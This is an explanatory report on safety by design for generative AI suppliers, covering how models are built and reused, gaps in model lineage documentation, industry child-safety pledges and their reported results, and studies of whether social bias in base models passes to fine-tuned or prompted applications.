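# Safety by design for generative AI suppliers, and how flaws in data and models reach later applications

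## How generative models are built, supplied and reused

A generative model is a computer program that learns to produce text, images, audio or video by training on very large collections of existing material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment written for governments, estimates that training a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few organisations do it for that reason, and many more build products on a model from a supplier, meaning whoever developed the model or makes it available. This arrangement is usually called a supply chain, with training data at the upstream end and finished applications at the downstream end. A flaw introduced upstream may reach the applications downstream, which is a large part of the case for safety by design, the principle that developers should find and reduce foreseeable harms, starting before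 a product exists.

An imaginary recruitment company wants software that reads CVs and scores each one against a job description. It cannot afford to train its own model, so it builds the software on another firm's model. Real developers of hiring software have made every choice the company faces below.

### From raw data to a released model

The developer first collects data such as web pages, books, code and images. Its staff remove duplicates, filter out some of the harmful material and put the rest into a form that a model can train on. The developer then pretrains the model. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented pretraining and the later stages for six language models. The account is unusually full because the team also published its data and code. The largest of the six started from untrained weights, the adjustable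 numbers that determine a model's output. The team trained it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. The pretraining data for the family include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, which are machine-generated text. A developer can therefore import flaws from the software that generated such text, as well as from human writing.

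The team then continued training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, with longer documents and more examples of reasoning and following instructions. In post-training, it made five specialised versions of the model, for work such as search and scientific reasoning. For each version, the team let the model attempt tasks, scored the results automatically and adjusted the weights to favour success. It then merged the five into one model and finished with fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), using demonstrations of good answers. The team evaluated the model throughout, but in its own outline the safety check comes last, after the work on making the model run efficiently. The product is a file of numbers, 758 gigabytes for the largest K2-Horizon model, and nobody can simply read off from it which documents were used in training.

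A developer can release that file in two main ways. It can keep the weights and sell access through an interface, so that customers send text to its servers and get text back. Or it can publish the weights, making the model open-weight, so that anyone may download, alter and run it. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) observe in *Apertus 1.5* that the most capable language models are available only through proprietary interfaces, and that even the strongest open-weight releases typically come without their data or training code. Their own model, from a group of Swiss public institutions, is an exception, as is K2-Horizon.

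How a model is released determines who controls later changes to it. If the recruitment company's tool uses the model through an interface, the developer can replace that model. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, point out that such an update can introduce new biases or errors into a product without the knowledge of the organisation that runs it, which may also be unable to reverse the change. If the company downloads the weights instead, they stay the same. This protects it from unexpected changes, but it won't receive a correction unless someone tells it to download a new version. Xu and colleagues address this with a gated download. Users must first accept Apertus's acceptable-use policy, and the project can then reach those deployers with updates. It presumably cannot reach people who got a copy elsewhere.

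### How the recruitment company adapts a model

The cheapest option is prompt adaptation, in which the company writes instructions and adds a CV and a job description, without changing the model's weights. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) tested this approach with models from developers including Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each model received a masked CV and a job description and returned a relevance score, with no extra training. The estimated cost per thousand CV-and-job pairs ranged from $0.80 to $21, depending on the model, so a small firm can afford to screen many applicants with one page of instructions.

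Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model's weights. In *Augmented Fine-Tuned LLMs for Enhanced Recruitment Automation* (2025), researchers took four open-weight models, from Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and Google, and trained each on recruitment tasks. The starting model is called the base model. A company might also prefer open weights because it can run them on its own machines. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a CV-screening framework for the Japanese graduate market, is based on the argument that sending CVs to a commercial model creates a privacy risk, because they contain names and personal histories. Running the model locally keeps applicants' data on the company's machines, but it doesn't remove personal data that the developer may have left in the weights.

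A third route is distillation, in which a company trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to fine-tune a highly capable student. Because distillation needs only outputs, it works even when the teacher's weights are secret.

None of these steps creates a product by itself. The company still has to add software that extracts text from CVs, a cut-off score, a screen that shows the ranking to an employer's staff, and perhaps a filter on inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models from systems for this reason. It gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with an interface, web access and other parts. A bad result from the CV-screening tool could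 come from the model or from any other part of the system.

### Who can see and change what

Hopkins and colleagues sort the participants in AI supply chains by what they contribute, from suppliers of chips and cloud computing to consumers. Six parties matter most for flaws in data and models. One organisation often has several of these roles. The recruitment company, for example, is the deployer of the finished tool and is also an adapter if it fine-tunes the model.

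| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data collector | The raw material and where it came from | What goes into the dataset |
| Developer | Its training data, training logs and test results | The data mix, the training, the form of release; behind an interface, the model even after release |
| Hosting platform | The files, their documentation and download counts | Whether to list a model, and what uploaders must disclose |
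| Adapter | Its own fine-tuning data; the weights, if open; the original data only if the developer published them | The weights, or a student model's weights |
| Deployer (the recruitment company) | Its prompts, the CVs and the scores | Prompts, filters, cut-off scores, human review, choice of supplier |
| User (an employer's recruiter) | The score and whatever explanation comes with it | Whether to act on the score |

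The table leaves out job applicants because they never operate the tool, although their prospects depend on it. Both applicants and employers may see very little of how it works. When the campaign group Privacy International tested two AI recruitment platforms for its July 2026 investigation, *Humanless Resources?*, it found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, with little or no explanation of the scores. Even specialists can fail to find out which model a tool uses. The AI Agent Index's *LinkedIn Talent Agents* entry lists the model behind the hiring tool that LinkedIn launched in October 2024 as unclear, though likely one of OpenAI's.

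The table also shows that the developer can inspect the training data but doesn't know that its model will end up ranking accountants in Leeds, while the recruitment company knows this but usually cannot inspect the data. Hopkins and colleagues argue that, when something goes wrong, this split lets the deployer blame the model and the supplier blame the way the deployer integrated it.

### How many depend on how few

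A flaw in one model reaches further when many deployers rely on that model or on models related to it. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) give the best available picture of these dependencies in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, published in November. They started with 36 large model providers and ran Google searches about each, month by month from November 2022, for news of partnerships, investments and other deals. A language model then read the roughly 13,000 documents they found and extracted every relationship between two organisations. After cleaning, the map held 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

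Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links on the map. If we count only links in which one organisation supplies another with goods, services or access, 852 organisations are within two steps downstream of OpenAI and 1,019 are within two steps downstream of Google. The second step matters because a customer may never deal with the developer. For example, the map shows that ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business.

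Cen and colleagues measured concentration among companies with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, Σ*sᵢ*², where *sᵢ* is company *i*'s share of all links. The index equals 1 when one company holds all the links and 1/*n* when *n* companies hold equal shares, so its reciprocal is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index.

| Type of link | Companies | Share held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
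|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

These are counts of reported relationships, not market shares. The researchers acknowledge that starting the search with 36 model providers makes those providers look central. The method also counts a relationship again in each month that the press mentions it, so Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which appears in all 48 months, counts far more than a contract reported once. Cen and colleagues nevertheless think that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. The extraction also seems sound. Of 50 relationships the researchers checked by hand, 45 were correct in every field, and four of the other five had sources that could no longer be checked.

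Their finding that concentration is rising looks weaker. The top tenth's share of links grew, and so did the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. But both can rise just because many small companies join the map, and the equivalent number of equal companies also rose, which by itself suggests less concentration. The evidence on the level of concentration is firmer, with a few dozen companies at most accounting for most of the recorded supply of models.

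### Gaps in the record of which model came from which

Press reports cover deals between companies, but little of the much larger traffic in open-weight models, most of which passes through hosting platforms, especially Hugging Face. If the recruitment company downloads a model there, it may well be getting a fine-tuned version of someone else's fine-tuned model. To learn what it has inherited, the company needs to know which earlier models its own was derived from.

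Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide explains that uploaders can use a model card, a documentation file that accompanies the weights, to name a base model and the training datasets, and to mark their model as a fine-tune, a compressed copy or a merger of several others. Model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, and in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a survey of about two million models on the platform, 67% had one. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that uploaders report a model's descent themselves and that no mechanism exists to verify these reports.

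While designing a storage system that needed to know which models were related, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026, *TensorDex*) found that only 25.8% of the 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 carried usable information about their base model. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% lacked it. Models trained from scratch have no base model to name, but they explain almost none of the gap, because the researchers count 99.6% of the models on the platform as fine-tuned derivatives. They add that some existing entries are wrong because users copy them from other repositories.

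Other documentation is about as thin. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automated tool over the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool found training datasets listed for 39.35% of them, technical limitations for 16.74% and an assessment of safety risks for 9.76%. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the tool found no statement of intended use for any model, which is hard to believe and suggests that it misses some of what people write.

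An outsider can work out to some extent which model was fine-tuned from which by examining the models themselves. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and the model's descendants tend to keep that increase. Ogawa and colleagues used this trace to rebuild 25 small family trees. When they had the fine-tuning examples, they identified the right parent 74% of the time, against about 17% by chance in a typical tree. But they also knew the original ancestor, had access to every model in the family and knew the full list of tasks used in training. A recruitment company browsing a platform of nearly three million models has none of these advantages.

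### Three kinds of flaw and three ways they matter

We consider three kinds of upstream flaw here. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people, such as a lower score for the same CV under a different name. A privacy violation occurs when a model or its training data exposes personal information. Unlawful content is material the developer had no right to hold or copy; the gravest case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

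Such a flaw can reach later applications through the model's weights. If the recruitment company fine-tunes an open-weight model that associates engineering with men, it starts from weights that already encode the association, and whether the association survives fine-tuning has to be tested. A model can also reproduce a flaw in its outputs, for instance when the tool writes a stranger's phone number into a candidate summary. This can happen even when the company uses the model through an interface and never receives the weights. Similarly, a student model can pick up a teacher model's bias from the teacher's outputs alone. Finally, many applications can repeat the same flaw. If twenty employers use screening tools built on one base model, an applicant whom that model underrates may lose the chance of a job at all twenty.

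A phone number may remain in a base model's weights for years without any prompt extracting it, while a skewed score from a recruitment company's tool may come from the company's own past hiring data rather than the base model. Tests of the tool can catch the skewed score, but they will probably miss the phone number, and they cannot show that a competitor's tool is turning down the same people.

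## What safety by design means and what suppliers have promised

Safety by design is the effort to find and reduce foreseeable harms at every stage of a product's life. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published three principles under that name in 2019. "Service provider responsibility" means the burden of keeping users safe falls on the company rather than on the users themselves. "User empowerment and autonomy" means giving people effective controls and ways to report harm. "Transparency and accountability" means publishing enough about safety measures for others to judge them. The principles are voluntary, though Australia has since made binding rules that cover some AI services.

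The regulator extended the idea to generative AI in August 2023, the month it received its first reports of sexually explicit content that students had generated. Announcing the new position statement in eSafety's *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant argued that harms would get worse as the technology spread unless companies built in safeguards from the outset. eSafety's *DISR AI submission* (2024), written for the Australian industry department, also includes constant monitoring for unanticipated harms after a product's release as part of safety by design.

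### What a developer has to do at each step

The August 2023 statement covers ten steps in the life of a generative model. The five that matter most for a developer are data selection, training, refinement, release, and reintegration, in which generated content becomes training data for later models.

*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) is a more practical guide to this work from two nonprofits: Thorn, which builds technology to defend children from sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which works on responsible technology. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn told Marketplace, in *Rethinking the lifecycle of AI when it comes to deepfakes and kids*, that eSafety had established the framework and the new guidelines made it more specific. The guide covers only sexual harms against children, but most of its recommendations would make sense for other harms too.

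A developer should know where its data come from and avoid sources with a known risk of containing CSAM. If it can't tell whether anyone has audited a dataset, it should scan the files itself, using hash matching (which compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) and classifiers that detect new material. It should also report what it finds to the dataset's curators, which helps other developers who use the same data.

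Thorn and All Tech Is Human ask developers of open models to keep images of children out of training datasets that contain adult sexual content, because a model may combine the two even if its training data includes no abusive images. They also call for red teaming throughout development, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. Developers are expected to use the results to make the next version less likely to fail on the same prompt.

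Testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material can itself be illegal. The two nonprofits suggest checking separately whether the model can produce adult sexual content and realistic images of children. If it does both well and is good at combining concepts, that is a warning sign. Developers can also feed the model's output straight into a classifier, which returns a score without anyone rendering an image.

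Before release, the developer should assess the finished model and fix any problems it finds, then release the model to a small group of users first. Reintegration is harder to control, because generated material spreads online and other developers collect it. The nonprofits recommend marking generated images and videos with their origin, mainly so that police can tell them from photographs of children who need rescuing. The marks would presumably also help later developers recognise and filter out generated images, if nobody has removed the marks.

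### Privacy, security and moderation

Privacy by design aims to collect and expose as little personal information as possible, and security by design aims to stop attackers from breaking into a system or manipulating it. The imaginary recruitment company's CV-screening tool could meet both aims and still give women lower scores for engineering jobs. Safety by design also covers that harm.

These aims can also conflict. Thorn and All Tech Is Human suggest that developers of closed models consider requiring users to log in for high-risk uses. Identifying information helps police trace offenders, but a privacy engineer would normally want to collect less of it. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines keeps its applicants' CVs private, but the model's developer cannot notice misuse.

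Moderation after the event means removing content or banning accounts once someone has done something wrong. Safety by design includes moderation but requires other measures too. To show why timing matters, the two nonprofits compare generative AI with the early internet. They argue that engineers planned for internet security from the start but nobody thought seriously about abuse of children until the 1990s. That is a generous account of early internet security, which was notoriously weak, but they seem right that protection is much harder to add once millions of people have copies of a technology.

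### What the companies signed

Thorn and All Tech Is Human began meeting with AI companies in July 2023, according to their comment to the US standards agency NIST, *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*. The companies announced their pledges in April 2024. Polgar's *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* names ten of the companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Thorn's *Generative AI Principles* adds Invoke, which makes image-generation software and joined in July 2024.

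Some important suppliers are missing from Thorn's list of signatories, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Hugging Face is also missing, although it contributed to the 2024 guidelines.

The pledge has nine principles, three for each stage of a model's life, and the guidelines add 23 more specific mitigations.

| Stage | Principles, in short | Main mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Keep CSAM out of training data; test for abuse throughout; mark generated content | Vet and scan data; separate children from adult sexual content; red team; add marks of origin |
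| Deploy | Protect the service from abuse; host models responsibly; encourage other developers to take ownership of safety | Scan prompts and outputs; let users report problems; act against offenders; assess models before giving access |
| Maintain | Remove harmful tools; invest in research; fight CSAM on the company's own platforms | Delist services that "nudify" children; remove models built to make CSAM; reassess models already hosted |

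Thorn and All Tech Is Human rate the expected impact of their mitigations as "significant" or "incremental". They rate scanning data, red teaming and assessing models before release as significant, and written bans on abusive use, phased releases and child safety sections in model cards as incremental. These ratings are estimates, but they imply that testing a model has more impact than writing policies for it.

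### Three cases that test the definition

Metaphysic, which makes photorealistic video for film studios, cleaned its data thoroughly but did little testing of its model. According to *Safety by Design*, the full version of Thorn's first annual review (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Metaphysic's moderators checked every piece of training data, and its software separated sexual content from depictions of children. The company had done only two trial rounds of red teaming and said its data governance made emergency red teaming unnecessary.

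Thorn recorded this as an unmet commitment, and the definition supports that verdict. Metaphysic said its sexual-content detector was around 95% accurate and acknowledged that its age-estimation tools did worse, so some unsuitable combinations could get through. Even if the data were cleaned perfectly, the developer could still only guess what the model could do. The danger was reduced because only Metaphysic's employees could use the models and moderators reviewed every output. A public release would have ended the restriction to employees and probably the review of every output.

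If an open-weight image model's only safeguard is a filter on its outputs, anyone who downloads the model can remove that safeguard. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend scanning prompts and outputs only for closed models, where the developer has direct access to both. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to build protection into the data and the weights. If the developer can't repair an unsafe model, the nonprofits recommend offering it only as a hosted service, not as a download. Civitai, a website where people share image models, reports that it restricts certain models this way.

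This developer fails the test because it could easily have foreseen that someone would remove the filter. The remedy has drawbacks, though. A recruitment company that wants to keep CVs on its own machines can't do so with a hosted model, and withdrawing a download doesn't affect copies people already have.

Finally, imagine that a developer tests its language model carefully and forbids customers to rank job applicants with it, but the recruitment company does so anyway. The ban alone isn't enough, because the guidelines also ask developers to log violations of their rules and act on them. This is much easier for a developer that sells access through an interface than for one that has published its weights. If this developer enforced the ban where it could and told customers about the risk, it has arguably met the standard, and the recruitment company is mainly to blame. Because safety by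 design concerns how a developer works, a harmful outcome is a reason to look for a failure in that work but doesn't prove one, and a good record may be due to luck.

### What the companies reported

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), the October summary of the first annual review, lists hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts to generate harmful content, the removal of hundreds of models built to make abuse imagery, and millions of warning messages. Thorn concludes that safety by design works when companies apply it rigorously.

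I̶t̶ The figures are too weak for that conclusion.

Civitai detected 338,292 of the 341,594 abusive prompts that companies counted in the full report, and it was the only company to give a figure for warning messages. These numbers also come from moderating services already in use, so they are little help in judging whether anyone built a safer model. A rising count could mean better detection or more abuse.

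Thorn states in both the summary and the full report that it did not verify any of the data. At least one figure looks wrong. The interim updates from Thorn (2025) show that in October 2024 Civitai reported preventing over 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making CSAM. The annual report puts the total since Civitai joined at 380, but a running total can't fall unless someone has corrected it or changed what it counts.

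The gaps that Portnoff and Simpson list are more informative than the totals.

| Company | What it reported | Examples of what it had not yet done |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Removed 282 models capable of producing abusive content | Assess uploaded models before hosting them; match files against a verified CSAM list |
| Invoke | Detected 3,302 abusive prompts | Scan users' uploads for known CSAM; scan generated images |
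| Metaphysic | Audited 100% of its datasets and found no CSAM | Red team consistently |
| Mistral AI | Audited 100% of its datasets | Scan the outputs of its hosted models; add child safety sections to model cards |

Mistral's 100% figure refers to filtering for nudity and similar content. Portnoff and Simpson point out that this filtering can miss CSAM, which may have features that ordinary adult material lacks, and that exploitative images of children may not involve nudity. A signatory can also pass on a model from a supplier that has made no commitments. Mistral got its image generation from another developer, Black Forest Labs, and had not confirmed what protections that company used.

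Each company could choose whether Thorn analysed its answers for gaps, so only these four have published gaps. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI described their measures without a gap analysis, while Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI supplied links to their own reports. The blank entries for those seven companies are therefore not evidence that they kept all their promises.

Thorn found that almost no open-source releases across the industry included marks of origin, and that the simple metadata some companies used was too easy to strip. Hosting platforms and search engines did not consistently check models before listing them or remove abusive tools from results. Thorn saw no meaningful measures to stop people from using AI agents to automate sexual extortion, or code-writing models to build "nudifying" services. It also called for independent evaluation, because a company's own testers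 have blind spots, and for legal arrangements that let outsiders test models safely.

### Is the promise too vague to check?

Safety by design could be criticised as too vague, and parts of the pledges are worded so loosely that it would be hard to prove a company had broken them. Meta (2024) committed to the principles "to be applied as appropriate". The shared text asks companies to "endeavor" to provide information about their models, and to consider watermarks "as technically feasible".

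The specific mitigations are easier to test. Thorn could record the gap at Civitai because it can check whether a company matches files against a verified list. But companies were free to commit to the principles without the mitigations, and the mitigations set no minimum standards. Thorn and All Tech Is Human let each company decide how accurate its detectors should be and how often to test. Civitai put the accuracy of its output detectors at 75% to 80%, and Thorn recorded no gap for that part of the pledge. An assessor can therefore confirm that a safeguard exists, but has no standard for judging whether it is good enough.

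Outsiders can check some commitments for themselves:

| Commitment | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Publish safety reports | Look for them; Stability AI, for example, promised one every year from 2025 |
| Ban abusive use and accept reports | Read the terms and try the reporting form |
| Include child safety in model cards | Read the cards |
| Warn people who search for abusive material | Try a search, subject to the law; Thorn noted that an obvious term brought up no warning on Civitai |
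| Mark generated images | Generate a harmless image, look for the mark and try to remove it |
| Keep CSAM out of training data | Very little, unless the developer publishes the data |
| Red team every model | Read the developer's account; the law limits attempts to repeat the tests |

Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* contains the reporting promise in the first row, and the annual review links to a report from the company. Unfortunately, several of the measures that are easiest to check, such as bans, warnings and model cards, are rated as incremental in the guidelines. Clean data and red teaming matter more, but outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for them.

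Disclosure is not obviously improving either. Xiong, Liang and Bommasani (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that major developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque areas. Some of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly included companies, but 40 is still a low score.

Thorn hopes that formal standards will lead to third-party audits. In March 2024, IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards, approved a project to write a recommended practice for protecting children throughout the life of a generative model. The working group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to ballot, and IEEE still listed the project as active that November. IEEE recommended practices are advisory, so even an approved version would not bind anyone by itself, but it could give auditors a common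 list to work from.

In December 2025 Thorn also announced a safety protocol written with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Thorn (2025) describes it as a roadmap for developers and model-hosting services, covering training, deployment, hosting and moderation. On 26 May 2026 Thorn's public progress page for the original pledges still listed only the first annual report, whose figures end in April 2025.

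## Whether social biases pass from a base model to the applications built on it

The case for making developers deal with social bias assumes that bias in a base model will reach the products built on it. Researchers have tested this many times, and their results seem to conflict, mostly because each team changed and measured different things.

Intrinsic bias is bias measured in the base model before it is given a task, for example by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "he is a surgeon" and "she is a surgeon". Extrinsic bias is bias measured as the model performs a task, for instance when a classifier recognises surgeons less often in biographies of women. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) coined the term "bias transfer hypothesis" in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* for the claim that stereotypes in a pretrained model pass into models fine-tuned from it and cause harm there.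 Later researchers have also applied the term to prompting.

One test is to measure bias in the base model (intrinsic bias) and in the fine-tuned model (extrinsic bias) for many occupations and see whether the two correlate. Steed and colleagues found correlation coefficients (ρ) of 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. But this doesn't show that the intrinsic bias caused the extrinsic bias. The web text used in pretraining probably has more male surgeons than female ones, and so do the online biographies used in fine-tuning. A model could learn the stereotype from the biographies alone, and the two measures would correlate even if fine-tuning had erased everything the model learned in pretraining. To find out whether the base model causes the bias, researchers have to change the base model and see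 whether the bias in the task changes too.

### Changing a language model before fine-tuning it

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on one dataset while using a method that reduces bias. They then discarded its final classification layer and fine-tuned the rest on a second dataset with no further attempt to reduce bias.

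One task was detecting hate speech. Classifiers for this task tend to flag harmless sentences, such as "I am a Muslim", just because they mention a group. The researchers ran each classifier on 77,000 template sentences and measured how far each group term's false-positive rate was from the overall rate. They added up these gaps, so a lower score means less bias. Their data came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

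| Training | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only, no debiasing | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both datasets, no debiasing | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both datasets, debiasing on the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final dataset only, with debiasing | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the benefits of debiasing a base model carry over to models fine-tuned from it. Their results clearly support this when both datasets came from Gab. When the dataset changed, much of the improvement came from the extra training rather than the debiasing, and the remaining difference was small compared with the variation between runs. Debiasing during the final fine-tuning worked much better in all three cases.

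Debiasing in the final stage didn't always work better, though. Classifiers of toxic posts often flag harmless tweets in African American English, and debiasing in the final stage made this slightly worse. Debiasing in the earlier stage raised the share of these harmless tweets that the classifier correctly left alone from 78.8% to 81.2%. On a different task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, training first on biographies widened the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 8.0 points to 10.5. Debiasing in that first stage reduced the gap only to 9.3.

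Steed and colleagues changed RoBERTa more drastically. In some runs they used an algorithm to remove gender associations from its word representations. In others they added random noise to those representations or replaced all the pretrained weights with random numbers. They then fine-tuned each version to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, or to flag toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

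The debiasing algorithm hardly changed the bias in the occupation task. However strongly the team applied it, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had originally used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". The strongest evidence comes from the version with random weights, which had no stereotypes to pass on. After fine-tuning, its biases across the 28 occupations still correlated at 0.93 with those of the normal model, so the biographies alone were evidently enough to produce the bias.

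A regression analysis supported the same conclusion. When the share of women's biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was 6.5% higher. Reducing the base model's own bias by about as much as the debiasing algorithm did for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5%. The base model mattered more for toxic comments than for biographies. When its sentiment towards a group was one standard deviation more negative, there were 3.7% more false positives, compared with 6.3% more for a 10% rise in the share of toxic mentions in the fine-tuning data.

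The base model matters in one respect, because it seems to supply associations that simple edits to the fine-tuning data don't remove. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men's and women's biographies within each occupation in the fine-tuning data, the pattern of bias stayed almost the same (ρ = 0.94). Removing comments that mentioned particular groups helped only when the model had no pretraining.

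Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work at the bank Wells Fargo with BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa. They too found that the fine-tuning dataset explained most of the bias and that balancing the pronouns didn't help. They then searched for words that BERT represented as close to "he" or "she" and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This reduced the pretrained model's bias for every occupation.

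That result is more encouraging than one of the paper's summaries, according to which changes to the fine-tuning data work only without pretraining. It may also explain why balancing the pronouns failed. A biography can reveal gender through many other words, and a classifier can learn from those words whatever the balance of men and women in the dataset.

### When fine-tuning has nothing to correct

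Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, reached a less reassuring conclusion about image classifiers. They began with a linear classifier because the mathematics is simple. Its score for an input **x** is **w**·**x**, where **w** is the list of weights. Each step of fine-tuning on an example **x**ᵢ adds some multiple of **x**ᵢ to the weights, so at the end

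**w**_new = **w**_old + *c*₁**x**₁ + *c*₂**x**₂ + … + *c*ₙ**x**ₙ.

Suppose a feature **v** is unrelated to everything in the fine-tuning data, so that **x**ᵢ·**v** = 0 for every example. Then **w**_new·**v** = **w**_old·**v**, and the classifier relies on that feature exactly as much as it did before fine-tuning. Such features always exist when there are fewer examples than input dimensions. A bias therefore survives if the fine-tuning data are unrelated to it, even if those data are fair in other respects.

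Modern networks aren't linear, so the team tested real ones. They put a yellow square on some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and trained a model on it. After fine-tuning on other image collections without yellow squares, the new classifiers still made mistakes when the team added the square. The effect was weaker when they retrained the whole network than when they retrained only its last layer. They then added yellow squares to the fine-tuning images at random, so that the square no longer predicted anything. Retraining the whole network on these images removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not.

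Biases that nobody had planted also persisted. ImageNet models associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. They remained sensitive to these shapes after fine-tuning on a dataset with no tennis balls, even when the researchers retrained every layer. Models trained from scratch on the same dataset did not show this sensitivity. Salman and colleagues also trained a model to judge whether faces were young or old, using photographs in which most of the old people were men. They then retrained it on women's faces alone, half of them young and half old, but it was still more likely to classify a man as old. Adding men to the balanced dataset didn't solve the problem when the team retrained only the last layer.

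Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They made a biased base model by training it to tell men from women, and compared it with three models trained on other labels, such as whether someone was wearing a hat. They fine-tuned each model on 1,024 photographs of celebrities to recognise one of 11 features. Starting from the biased model made no difference to the gap between women's and men's false-positive rates for seven features, but widened it for the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes).

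A fine-tuned model was more likely to inherit bias from its base model when the feature it was trained to recognize was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, when that feature was harder to see than gender, and when there were few fine-tuning photographs. The base model stopped affecting bias after about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

Fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data corrected much of the bias. In one test, when women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in that data, a popular pretrained model had a gap of 46 percentage points between men's and women's false-positive rates. Raising women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of performance. Raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points, but performance fell slightly. Giving more weight to existing photographs of women, which required no new photographs, reduced the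 gap from 45 points to 17 at the same 40% level.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze some layers. This is only part of the explanation, since Salman and colleagues also found biases that survived when they retrained every layer on data that contained nothing to contradict those biases. Both teams removed biases by retraining the whole network on data that did contradict them, so their experiments conflict less than their conclusions do.

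### What happens when the weights stay the same

None of these experiments used prompt adaptation, which is probably how most small companies adapt a model. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested it in *Bias after Prompting* with four models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. These are causal language models, which predict the next token as chatbots do, and they are much larger than BERT and RoBERTa, which are masked language models that learn by filling in blanks.

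The researchers used WinoBias, a test of 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun. A sentence might read "The mechanic phoned the nurse because she was late." In half of the sentences the grammar doesn't settle whom the pronoun refers to, and in the other half only one answer is possible. The researchers measured intrinsic bias by checking which occupation the model favoured when it continued the text. To measure extrinsic bias, they turned each sentence into a multiple-choice question, asked either with no examples (zero-shot) or after three worked examples (few-shot).

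For each occupation, the team calculated a selection bias:

selection bias = (rate at which the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male) − (rate when the pronoun is female)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses appear in 80 sentences with a male pronoun and 80 with a female one. The model picks the nurse in 20 of the first group (25%) and 60 of the second (75%). The selection bias is 25 − 75 = −50 percentage points, and the minus sign means the model associates nursing with women. If the model instead picks the nurse 32 times (40%) and 48 times (60%) with a multiple-choice prompt, the selection bias is −20 points.

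The team averaged this figure over 40 occupations, ignoring the signs so that male and female stereotypes wouldn't cancel out. It also calculated the correlation between the intrinsic and extrinsic figures. A high correlation shows that the pattern of stereotypes has survived, but the stereotypes may still be weaker than before. If the bias for every occupation shrank by 60%, for example, the average would also fall by 60% but the correlation would be a perfect 1.

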